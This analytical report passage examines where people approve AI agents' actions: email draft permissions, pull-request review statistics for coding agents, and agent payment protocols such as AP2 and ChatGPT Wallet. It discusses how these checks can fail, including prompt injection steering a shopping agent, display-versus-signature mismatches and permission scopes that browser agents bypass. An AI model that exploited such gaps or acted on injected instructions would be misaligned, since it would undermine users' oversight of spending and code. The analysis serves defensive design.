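An agent that cannot send messages can still use its existing permission to change a draft the employee wrote, or one they checked an hour ago, and the employee will then send the altered version. The employee therefore has to read the message when they send it, as with Superhuman's daily updates.

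Developers can also remove the separation by requesting both permissions. Veryfront's *Microsoft Outlook*, the documentation for one such connector, lists Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send among the permissions the connector requests. Veryfront marks the sending tool as requiring write authority, but its own software performs this check, not Microsoft's. Permission scopes also don't restrict an agent that works through a browser, which can press Send itself if the user has signed it in to webmail.

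For the small firm with the unpaid invoice, Outlook with only the Mail.ReadWrite permission gives the strongest guarantee that the agent cannot send the reply. With Gmail, the firm has to trust the agent's maker to prevent sending. Neither provider offers a permission that only allows creating new drafts, which is what a drafting agent needs.

### What Superhuman's figures measure

A vendor has published some evidence on what users do with the drafts. In his announcement, Vohra reported that users send 40 percent of Auto Drafts within a day and that "60% are sent unedited". He didn't say what the 60 percent is a share of. AI Central reads it as a share of the drafts sent within a day, which seems the most likely meaning. Of every 100 drafts, users would then send 24 unedited and 16 after editing on the first day. If Vohra meant 60 percent of all drafts, users would have to send at least 20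 of every 100 unedited after the first day, which seems unlikely for a tool meant for fast replies.

These are Superhuman's own counts from a beta test, and Vohra gives neither the number of users nor the period. People who join the beta of a paid mail program probably want its drafts more than most office workers do. Vohra also says each draft saves nine minutes, which he calculates as three hours a week for someone who replies to four emails a day. This total assumes a five-day week and that all four replies come from drafts worth sending. It is unclear whether the nine minutes account for the time users spend reading drafts they reject.

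The figures don't support AI Central's much larger conclusion that routine messages make up most professional email and that models can write them from context alone. They count drafts, so a difficult email that the user answered from scratch appears only as an unsent draft, or not at all if the software didn't draft a reply. AI Central also treats the edited drafts as the limit of what the software can do, which leaves out the 60% of drafts that users didn't send that day. Users may have deleted those, ignored them, sent them later or phoned instead.

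Users may have checked the 24 untouched drafts before sending them. A reply such as "Thursday at three works for me" needs no editing if it is right, and the user can check it with a glance at the calendar. A user may also read all the versions on offer and choose the second without editing it. Users also delete the worst drafts, so the ones they send should need fewer corrections than the average draft.

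Editing a draft doesn't prove that the user checked it carefully, either. The employee could change "Dear" to "Hi" in the reply to the supplier and never notice that it promises payment on the wrong day. To learn whether users examine their drafts, Superhuman would need to record other things, such as how long a draft was open before the user sent it, whether the user looked at the email it answers, and, most importantly, what the user does when the draft contains a known mistake.

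Announcing the earlier scheduling feature in *New in Superhuman Mail*, Vohra wrote that users would at first edit and then send, and that soon they "wouldn't need to edit at all". At that point the rate of unedited drafts would not show whether users were reviewing them, since careful and careless users alike would send drafts unchanged.

### How a draft shapes the reply

A draft proposes what to answer as well as how to word it. AI Central reports that in a test by the technology site TechCrunch, Auto Drafts drafted replies that confirmed the embargo terms in press pitches (an embargo is a promise not to publish before a set date), proposed meeting times and redirected requests that fell outside the tester's job. One draft agreed to a meeting after midnight. The software learned from the tester's correction and declined similar times in later drafts.

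The midnight meeting is an easier mistake to catch than the embargo, because accepting an embargo is a sensible reply that also binds the journalist. Without a draft, the journalist would have to decide to accept and then write the acceptance. A draft reduces this to one click, while refusing or bargaining means choosing another version or typing. The model therefore chooses which reply is easiest to send.

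Drafted replies may lead people to agree to more than they otherwise would. Superhuman's figures cannot test this because they cover only what users did with drafts, not what the same users would have written without them. A proper test would give some people drafts and others none for the same incoming messages, and compare how often each group agreed, promised or refused. It would also vary the answer in the drafts, since drafted refusals might make people more guarded in the same way.

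Offering several versions should weaken the effect, particularly if one says yes and another says no, but the user is still choosing among the model's answers. If the right response to the supplier is to ask for a copy of the invoice before promising anything, and no version does that, the employee has to think of it without help. The drafts may also affect style over time, because the software learns how the user writes from their sent emails. Unless Superhuman excludes messages that began as Auto Drafts, the software will gradually learn from its own prose.

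Some users avoid all of this by refusing the drafts. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) describes several months of running Muse, Dots and Duet on his inbox. He always turns down replies that the agents draft unprompted, though he doesn't think they are bad. He wants to know what goes out in his name and what he is "signing up for", and he finds the necessary checking tedious. One user's habits prove little about others, but the nine-minute figure may leave out the effort of this checking. For someone who writes quickly and checks carefully, reviewing a draft can take as much effort as writing the email.

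Siegler does let the agents decide which emails he sees. Each morning they summarise his inbox, and a page he built in Muse lists the messages he needs to answer, with deadlines and reply links. At first he also checked the inbox himself, but after a few months he largely stopped because the agents had proved good at picking out the important mail. AI Central argues that this sorting was always the part of email that took the most effort. Siegler's experience fits that argument, since he gladly handed over the sorting but still writes his own replies.

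Agents also sort messages without staging that step for review. The user can catch a badly written reply in the Drafts folder, but if the agent wrongly judges a message unimportant, it writes no draft and the user has nothing to review. Siegler half-jokingly tells people who haven't heard from him to blame his agent. If the accounts agent had filed the supplier's email as noise, the employee would have found an empty list, and the invoice would have stayed unpaid.

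## Coding agents that open pull requests for people to merge

The accounts agent left the employee the reply, the payment, and a pull request that fixes the invoice parser. Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, which stores every past version, and they edit copies of the files called branches. One branch, often named "main", holds the version the firm runs. Anyone who wants to change it edits another branch and opens a pull request, which is a request to bring those edits into main. Merging the pull request adds the edits to main, so merging is the commit step for code.

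The employee reads the change as a diff, a listing of the exact lines it removes and adds. Here the diff might remove one line that expects the day before the month and add three that accept either order. The employee has only these four lines to read, though the whole program may have a hundred thousand. The results of automated tests appear next to the diff. A test is a small program that runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. A test for the parser might run it on twenty old invoices whose amounts the firm already knows.

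The hosting platform blocks changes to a protected branch until certain conditions are met, typically that the tests pass and someone other than the author has approved. The platform enforces this on its own servers, so the rule holds even when a programmer is in a hurry or an agent has lost track of its instructions. People can also propose changes without having permission to merge them. Gmail doesn't offer the equivalent separation between creating a draft and sending it.

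Programmers built the pull request system for each other, because several people work on the same files at once and open-source projects accept changes from strangers. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) describes the routine: a contributor proposes a change, and the project's integrators review it and then merge or close it. Simple bots were already labeling, testing and reviewing pull requests before coding agents began opening them. The system therefore already had a queue of proposed changes, a display of exactly what would change and a lock on merging. It also allows a partial undo, since someone can restore the old code after a bad merge, but that doesn't recover money already lost because a new parser misread a week of invoices.

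A diff also leaves out the rest of the program, which the reviewer may need to know. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 reviewer comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories. In 6.5 percent of them, the reviewer named existing code outside the change. For example, an agent edited a documentation page, and the reviewer pointed out that people more commonly use a different function, defined in a file the agent didn't change. The method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. Reviewers make similar comments on people's pull requests, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two.

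### GitHub's rules for its own agent

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in the background after someone with write access (permission to change the repository) assigns it a bug report or mentions it in a comment. The agent prepares a change in its own temporary environment, where it can run tests. GitHub also runs the platform and enforces the agent's limits there. The rules below come from GitHub's documentation as of June 2026.

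According to GitHub, the agent can upload its work to only one branch. If someone mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it uses that pull request's branch. Otherwise GitHub creates a new one. The agent cannot run Git, the version control program, to get around this limit, because it has only a simple upload operation. It also cannot mark its own draft as ready for review, or approve or merge a pull request.

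The documentation is less clear about who opens the pull request. The rules on merging refer to drafts that the agent creates. Elsewhere, GitHub describes a user who reads the diff on the agent's branch, asks for changes and creates the pull request when ready. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* also states that the agent doesn't create one automatically. Probably both happen, depending on how the user starts the task. If a user reads the diff before the pull request exists, the pull request may contain no record of it.

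The person who asked Copilot for a change cannot approve it. Required approvals are meant to ensure that two people know about each change, and if the requester could approve it, only one person would be involved. Someone who creates an automation, which starts the agent on a schedule or after an event, cannot approve the resulting work either, because GitHub attributes it to them. In the small firm, the employee who requested the parser fix would need a colleague's approval if the repository requires one. Otherwise, the employee can presumably merge the fix alone.

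By default, tests also don't run on Copilot's changes until a person with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". Workflows are the automated jobs on GitHub's machines that projects use to run their tests, and GitHub warns that they can be privileged and have access to secrets. It advises the person to read the proposed changes before approving, especially changes to the files that define the workflows. The reviewer therefore has to look at the code before the tests run and again when the results are in. A repository can turn off the approval requirement, and its workflows then run code that nobody has read.

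Before it finishes, the agent scans its code for security flaws, known malicious components and exposed passwords, and has Copilot's automated reviewer check it. Each change it saves names Copilot as author and the requester as co-author, and links to a log of the session. This is a good record of where the code came from, but the record of the approval is weaker. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that GitHub's branch protection and Copilot's rules tie an approval to the diff, but not to the evidence the reviewer saw or the version of the policy in force.

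### Codex and Devin

Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, according to Russo, while OpenAI's Codex uses the account of the developer who launched it. A Codex pull request therefore looks like the developer's own work. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so if a project requires approval, a second person still has to give it. If it doesn't, a developer with write access can launch Codex, open the pull request and merge it alone.

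Devin opens pull requests from a bot account, which can hide who launched it. In the repositories where Russo compared agents with people, the person who launched Devin could not be identified for 81 percent of its pull requests. A project can't stop people from approving pull requests they requested if it doesn't know who requested them.

### How often people merge agents' code

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a collection of 932,791 pull requests that Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code opened in 116,211 GitHub repositories. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (user bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity). The collection ends on 1 August 2025, so its acceptance rates describe much weaker agents than those of late 2026. Most of its pull requests are also from Codex. According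 to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the subset contains 21,799 from Codex and only 459 from Claude Code.

To compare agents with people, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, added 174,567 human pull requests from the same repositories and period. They divided the agents' pull requests by whether a bot account or a person's account had opened them, and labelled the second group "Human+AI". Given how the agents sign their work, this mostly separates Copilot and Devin from the other three. It doesn't show that a person wrote any of the code. Combining their subgroups gives these totals:

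| Who opened the pull request | Number closed | Share merged | Merged without feedback from another person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's bot account | 8,596 | 55.3% | 1.7% | 2.4 days |
| A person's account, using an agent | 23,765 | 81.1% | 79.0% | 0.4 days |
| A person's account, no agent detected | 169,250 | 82.7% | 19.8% | 3.1 days |

Projects merged agents' code about as often as people's when the pull request came from a person's account, and much less often when it came from a bot's. The bots' code may have been worse, but the account also matters because someone who launches Codex can throw away a bad attempt before opening a pull request and can often merge a good one alone. A bot's pull request can't be merged until somebody takes an interest in it.

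*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of pull requests that make programs faster, compared agents' pull requests with people's from the same repositories. Once a third party had approved, projects merged 95 percent of agents' pull requests and 96 percent of people's. Without such an approval, they merged 12 percent of agents' and 61 percent of people's, which the people who wrote them usually merged themselves. In the crewAI project, a person's pull request deleting some code was merged, while one from Devin's bot account making the same deletion stalled until Devin closed it for inactivity.

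Acceptance rates also depend heavily on which pull requests a study counts. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports 45 percent for Copilot and 83 percent for Codex. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 68 percent for Copilot, based on 2,194 pull requests. It includes only closed ones that had drawn a comment or review from someone other than their creator. Newer data on code that configures servers don't consistently favour agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) reports that projects merged 87.4 percent of 27,842 pull requests by "silent" agents, a category it separates from disclosed ones, and 78.9 percent of 199,343 by people. Its three estimates of the difference range from 8.5 points in the agents' favour to 4.0 points against them.

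### How quickly, and who looked

Russo found that 57.7 percent of the merged agent pull requests in the AIDev subset were merged within six minutes of opening. The merged agent pull requests that received any comment or review took a median of 2.2 hours. In repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people, 9.6 percent of agents' pull requests and 2.9 percent of people's were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment.

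Two minutes is enough to read the four-line parser fix, but hardly enough for a large change. The developer may already have read the code in the agent's window, though, which GitHub would not record. Fast merges therefore show that no second person took part, but not that nobody read the code.

Across 392 repositories, differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stayed open, even after Russo controlled for the agent, the size of the change, the project's popularity and other factors. In a repository one standard deviation slower than average, the typical wait was about 2.8 times as long for agents' pull requests and 2.2 times as long for people's. The average wait for agents' pull requests is therefore a poor guide to the wait in any particular project.

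The share of agent pull requests that get no review depends on which repositories are counted. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61 percent of 33,596 agent pull requests had no review. But in the repositories with human pull requests to compare, 29 percent of 9,616 agent pull requests had none, compared with 35 percent of 5,574 human ones.

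In those shared repositories, people reviewed agents' code about as often as each other's. At least one person took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of the human ones. The reviews differed, though. When a person reviewed an agent's code, an AI reviewer usually did too, and about a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as "fix this", compared with under 2 percent on people's code. These counts may overstate human review, because AI agents can post comments from a person's account. *Merged, Not Measured* found that 220 of 283 agent pull requests in crewAI had a comment posted from the maintainer's account but labeled as the work of AI agents.

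A few prolific users may account for much of the remaining difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures the share of pull requests formally reviewed by a person other than the author, in 2,135 repositories from organisations that develop AI. This rate stayed near 80 percent for code without traces of AI and was typically 8.1 points lower for code with them, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted by contributor. Among the heaviest automators, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30 percent. It was already only about 50 percent for them in early 2024, before traceable agent use, so part of the difference comes from who these people are.

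Pull requests without a human reviewer can be less likely to be merged. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), which covers 3,109 pull requests, projects merged 45 percent of those that only AI tools reviewed and 68 percent of those that only people reviewed. More of the first group were abandoned.

### Why people reject them

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects closed 1,497 of the 3,225 bug fixes (46 percent) from the four agents other than Codex without merging them. Many of the closed fixes may have worked, so 46 percent is not necessarily the agents' error rate.

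In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started from 11,048 closed agent pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars, removed those without any human comment, and checked a sample of 353 rejected and 364 merged ones by hand. In 35.7 percent of the rejections, the agent had clearly failed, meaning that a test broke or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Another 31.2 percent came from circumstances such as duplication, replacement by another change, or inactivity. For the remaining 33.1 percent, nobody had left a visible reason.

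Clear failures accounted for 48 percent of Codex's rejections in the sample but only 24 percent of Devin's, and a larger share of Devin's rejections were due to circumstances. This fits the difference in accounts, since Codex's user can filter out unwanted work before it becomes a pull request. Reviewers had asked for revisions or added their own corrections in 15.4 percent of merged pull requests, nearly all of them from Copilot or Devin. This happened in only one of Codex's 167 merged pull requests.

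Rejecting a pull request without comment does a project little harm, but it leaves others without the reason for the rejection. For example, a reviewer might close an agent's parser fix because a colleague has already repaired the parser. An agent that takes this as a judgment of its code will be wrong, and so will a researcher who counts it as a failure.

### A company that doubled its output

Open-source projects can ignore a pull request for months, but a company that sets a target for merged code cannot. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company with such a target. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company paid for the tools and did not limit their use. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers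 from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. That increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and with coworkers' output in the same month, and more cautiously estimated an increase of 1.46 times. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

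The share of pull requests that the company merged slipped from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, declined slightly. Review changed much more:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
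| A comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests had tripled while the number of people reviewing grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments per month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. Late in the period, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically. Among pull requests that still received a human review with comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

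A steady merge rate is weak evidence of the quality of this review, because the rate can stay level if the code gets worse while reviewers become less strict. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, and a large increase in broken code should have raised them. But a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

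He and colleagues also checked quality more directly. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other work. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so the extra fixes apparently reflect more activity overall rather than more cleanup. The check misses fixes by colleagues, security holes that nobody has found yet, and code that will be hard to change next year. Still, the result is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as He and colleagues conclude.

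In the study's comparison of pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, the AI-labelled ones were as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge. Human review declined across the company's work as a whole.

The records don't show whether the reviewers who approved silently had read the code. A test with known mistakes could show that, as it could for Superhuman's unedited drafts, but the study didn't include one.

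## Purchases and payments prepared by agents

Merging a pull request is a single step, but a purchase has several, and an agent can take some of them and leave the rest to a person. Someone chooses the goods and fills a basket. The shop fixes the final price, with tax and delivery. The buyer authorises the payment, which for a card means that the issuing bank checks the card and promises the shop the money. The shop then captures the money, meaning it collects what the bank promised, often only when it ships the goods. (Some shops reserve stock for a full basket, and authorisation usually blocks the sum on the card, so even an unfinished purchase can have side effects.)

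The earlier a person approves a purchase, the more can still change. An employee who approves a basket before the shop has fixed the price may pay more than expected. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed, an agent opens a checkout session with the goods and the buyer's details, updates it, picks a delivery option, and then either completes it with a payment or cancels it. Only completing it pays for the goods, so an agent can stage the purchase by stopping just before that step.

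### What the user and the merchant sign

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for proving to shops and banks what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login. Version 0.2, specified in *Agentic Payment Protocol*, was still current in August 2026.

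Its designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. Ordinary software with no language model in it, which they call the trusted surface, must therefore show the purchase to the user and collect consent. The trusted surface could be a wallet app on the user's phone or a fixed part of the shopping agent's own app.

Consent takes the form of two mandates, which are digitally signed statements. (Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the signed content.) The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. If the user is present, the purchase runs like this:

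1. The agent fills a cart with the merchant.
2. The merchant signs the finished checkout, which lists the goods, the prices and the total. The signature commits the merchant to fulfilling that cart.
3. The agent picks one of the user's payment methods and drafts the two mandates. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout.
4. The trusted surface shows the mandates to the user, who approves with, for example, a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both.
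5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, who checks that the cart hasn't changed and starts the payment.
7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout. It signs a receipt for the payment, and the merchant signs one for the order.

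If the purchase is later disputed, the hash links the two mandates and the two receipts. This record resembles the approval record in a guarded commit, but it has no defined place for the other offers the agent found or the user's original request. It can prove that the user approved a particular printer, but it cannot show whether the agent overlooked a cheaper one.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows either the user or the agent's provider to supply the user's signature. In the first arrangement, the user signs with a digital credential from an issuer that the merchant trusts, such as a bank. In the second, the provider collects the user's consent and signs with its own key, which it must keep out of the agent's reach. The second is simpler, but the merchant has to trust the provider's word that the user agreed.

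Under the specification, the trusted surface is supposed to show the user the content of the mandates. In the documentation's example request, though, the agent assembles the table for the user's screen (one Adult Holland Lop rabbit, 150 dollars) and the mandates for signature as separate pieces of data. A trusted surface that displayed the table without comparing it with the mandates could show the user one purchase and sign for another.

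### Buying while the user is away

AP2 also covers purchases that the agent makes later. The documentation's examples are shoes that the user wants once the price drops below 100 dollars and concert tickets that may sell out within minutes. If the agent left the finished order for the user to approve in the morning, the user could miss the price or the tickets.

Here the user signs open mandates, which set limits instead of naming a finished checkout. The agent repeats back what it understands the task to be, the user confirms on the trusted surface, and the signed mandates name the agent's own key as the only one that may use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them together with the user's open ones. (Articles about the first version of the protocol, such as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, use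 the names "intent mandate" for the limits and "cart mandate" for the finished purchase.)

In the documentation's worked example, the open mandates allow one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one merchant for at most 200 dollars, and they expire after an hour. The agent finds the shoes for 199 dollars and buys them. The merchant checks the limits on goods and shops, and the payment side checks those on money. If the checking software doesn't recognise a limit, the check fails. If the merchant cannot tell whether the cart meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished cart.

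The weakest part is the rule that an agent must not present a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a signed rejection of the first. The credential provider and the card network may refuse overlapping purchases, but the specification doesn't require them to. The protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker, yet it relies heavily on the agent to follow this rule. The documentation suggests putting ordinary code between the language model and the signing key, which would work if every agent's maker did it properly. By contrast, EffectMatch's own software marks an approval as used before anything runs.

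### An earlier commit point

When a user signs an instruction in advance, the signing becomes the commit point, at least for practical purposes. From then on the agent can complete a purchase at any time, without first giving the user a finished draft to discard. The user can still try to withdraw the instruction before the agent uses it. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent offer a way to manage active mandates and that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, but it leaves the management of mandates in outside wallets to others.

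Suppose the 4,200-euro invoice was for 30 label printers at 140 euros each, and the firm wants 30 more next week, when the employee is on holiday. The employee could approve a finished order now or sign limits within which the agent can place the order later.

| | Finished order | Pre-signed limits | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 4,200 euros | At most 5,000 euros | Pay up to 800 euros more |
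| Payee | The usual supplier | Any of three named suppliers | Buy from one the firm has never used |
| Goods | One model | Either of two models | Choose the worse one |
| Quantity | 30 | 30 | Nothing, as long as the limits list the goods |
| Returns | 30 days | No standard limit | Accept a sale without returns |
| Date | Today | Any day next week | Buy the day before a price cut |

Quantity is the safest of these, because the protocol's limit on goods requires an exact number of each. But if the employee signs a price limit and a payee limit without listing any goods, the agent could buy 10 printers or 35. The employee can also allow the agent to reuse a payment mandate, for example monthly for a year. At 5,000 euros each time, that comes to 60,000 euros unless a separate budget limit sets a lower total. (The specification defines the price limit in cents, but its own example for that limit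 reads 100.50. A programmer who followed the example could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.)

GitLab's objection to asking for consent "in the abstract" applies here too, since the employee approves purchases that nobody has seen yet. Here, though, software enforces the limits, whereas an instruction such as "buy some more printers" leaves everything to the agent. AP2's designers claim only that the limits bound the worst case. An injected instruction might still lead the agent to make a bad purchase, but not one above 5,000 euros or from a fourth supplier.

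Limits can catch a fraud that final review misses. In the forged invoice case, the employee approved the fraudster's account because the finished order looked normal. A payment to an unknown company would have failed if the employee had signed a list of permitted payees taken from the firm's own supplier records. This protection depends on the source of the list, because the agent also drafts the limits in this protocol. *Beyond Approved Actions* argues that an agent that sets the standard for its own work is only vouching for itself. The employee therefore has to review the limits as carefully as a finished order, and a forged payee is just as easy to miss there if it came from the same invoice.

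A price ceiling can also raise the price, since a seller who knows the buyer will pay up to 5,000 euros has a reason to ask for that much. The protocol puts the ceiling in the payment mandate, which the merchant doesn't need to see. But the payment processor does see it, and the protocol lets a merchant act as its own processor.

### What the person approved under other schemes

With the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the user agrees to a purchase in the chat program, which then obtains a token from the merchant's payment company. The protocol's *Delegate payment* limits the token to a single use before it expires, with one merchant, in one checkout session, and up to a maximum amount in one currency. If that maximum is the checkout total, as in the example in OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant cannot charge more than the user saw. The merchant still processes the payment and remains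 responsible for refunds.

The token's limits don't list the goods or include the user's signature. They identify the checkout session by its number, whereas Google's protocol uses a hash of the contents. If a fault replaced the 30 printers with 30 of another model at the same price, the token would presumably still work. The merchant's records would show what it sold, but any proof of what the employee saw would have to come from the chat program's records.

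OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a newer scheme, a wallet built with the card networks American Express, Mastercard and Visa that requires a security check for every purchase. It started on 13 November 2026 with Dots, for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026), the user sees the merchant, items, total and card for the fully prepared purchase and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. The network then provides credential confinement by issuing a substitute card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop handles the real card.

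OpenAI expects users to hand over whole purchases to agents in future, within limits set in advance, such as a spending cap, types of goods or a time period, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026). Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that Walmart already lets customers cap an agent's spending at 50, 100 or 200 dollars.

| Scheme | What the person approves | What ties the payment to it |
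|---|---|---|
| AP2, user present | A finished cart and its payment | Signatures over both, linked by a hash |
| AP2, user away | Limits on shops, goods, money and dates | The merchant and payment companies check the limits |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A purchase in the chat program | A single-use token with a maximum amount, merchant and session |
| ChatGPT Wallet | A finished purchase on the screen | A security check, then substitute card details from the network |

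Google's scheme, as written, gives the most precise answer, but shops don't have to use it. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a wider standard for how agents deal with shops, the signed mandates apply only if both the business and the agent's platform declare support for them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

### Payment files and shared keys

Companies can apply the two-person rule to bank payments. Accounting software writes a payment file that lists an account number, an amount and a date for each transfer, along with the number of transfers and their total. One employee uploads the file to the bank, which stores it and pays nothing until a second employee logs in separately, checks the file against the firm's records and releases it.

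EBICS, a standard that banks use for payment files mainly in Germany, France and Switzerland, includes a "transport" signature, which lets its holder submit a file but not authorise it. If a firm gives its agent only this signature, the agent can prepare and submit payments, but the bank's computers will not make them until an employee signs.

The agent shouldn't count as one of the two people in a two-person rule. If an employee asks the agent to prepare a payment and then releases it, one person has done both jobs, and the rule no longer stops a dishonest employee from paying a friend. GitHub's approval rule for Copilot prevents the same problem. The second employee also needs to check more than the totals. If the agent copied a wrong account number into one of 60 transfers, the number of transfers and the sum would still be right.

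On a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, no bank can hold back a payment, but the owners of a wallet can require several signatures. In a two-of-three wallet, three people each hold a key, and the network accepts a transfer only if two of them have signed it. Someone prepares an unsigned transaction with the recipient and the amount, then passes it to the key holders. Bitcoin has a standard file format for this, the partially signed Bitcoin transaction. On Ethereum, wallets such as Safe are programs on the ledger that check the signatures before releasing a payment. Safe's proposer role suits an agent well because a proposer can add a transaction to the queue but cannot sign it.

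Each signature covers the exact transaction, so changing the recipient invalidates the signature. This protects the signers only if they know what they are signing. In 2025 thieves robbed the crypto exchange Bybit by showing its signers a harmless transaction while they signed another. The firm also has to check how many keys its agents hold. If an agent holds one key of a two-of-three wallet, a single person can complete its payments, and if agents hold two, they can pay without a person. Once the network has accepted a transfer, no one can recall it, so committing a payment is more final than at a bank.

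Even an exact transaction can leave the amount received open. A signature on a currency trade usually fixes what the wallet pays and the minimum it must receive, because the rate can move before the trade goes through. The signers therefore approve a range, as the employee with the printers did.

### How much agents buy, and how often they get it wrong

Instant Checkout, OpenAI's first attempt to sell goods inside ChatGPT, started in September 2025 with Etsy and the shop platform Shopify. Few merchants joined. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch* reported that Shopify's president said in March 2026 that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that Walmart found shoppers were a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT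 as when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's own site. OpenAI gave up on the original plan.

Agent purchases grew in autumn as personal agents such as Muse emerged. Mastercard's head of product called their emergence a "turning point" in *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026). Daily spending through a Stripe wallet that Muse and other agents can use rose nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Stripe hasn't published the sums, so the starting point may have been tiny. Travel accounted for more than 40 percent of the spending in the latest week, and over half of the users who had bought something through an agent did so again.

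The other figures are small. Inc. Russia also reports that agents placed about 500 of Uber's roughly 320 million rides and orders in the last week of October, or one in 640,000. The research firm eMarketer forecasts that purchases agents carry out from start to finish will total 1.44 billion dollars in US online retail in 2026 and grow by only about 11 percent a year. (Digiday, which reports the forecast, gives 2.17 trillion dollars for 2030, almost certainly a misprint for the 2.17 billion that the growth rate implies.) Such slow growth is hard to reconcile with Stripe's figures, and one of the two is probably a poor guide to the next few years.

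Most people say they want to review a purchase before an agent makes it. In a survey by Okta, a company that sells login software, 31 percent of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without review, and 67 percent said they were unlikely to. Among early adopters of the technology, 62 percent were likely to. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* reports that only 6 percent were willing to let an agent buy on its own. The questions differed, and both surveys asked about intentions.

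In a survey of 300 UK firms by GoCardless, a payment company that sells a product in this market, 40 percent wanted to approve every payment action themselves and 21 percent would accept standing permissions with a cap. According to GoCardless' *What businesses really think about agentic payments* (2026), 28 percent said an agent should never change the payee or bank details without explicit approval. More firms, 33 percent, said this about raising an amount beyond a threshold, although a changed account number can cost a firm the whole payment. JPMorgan Chase has banned outside agents from logging in with customers' credentials, according to Inc. Russia.

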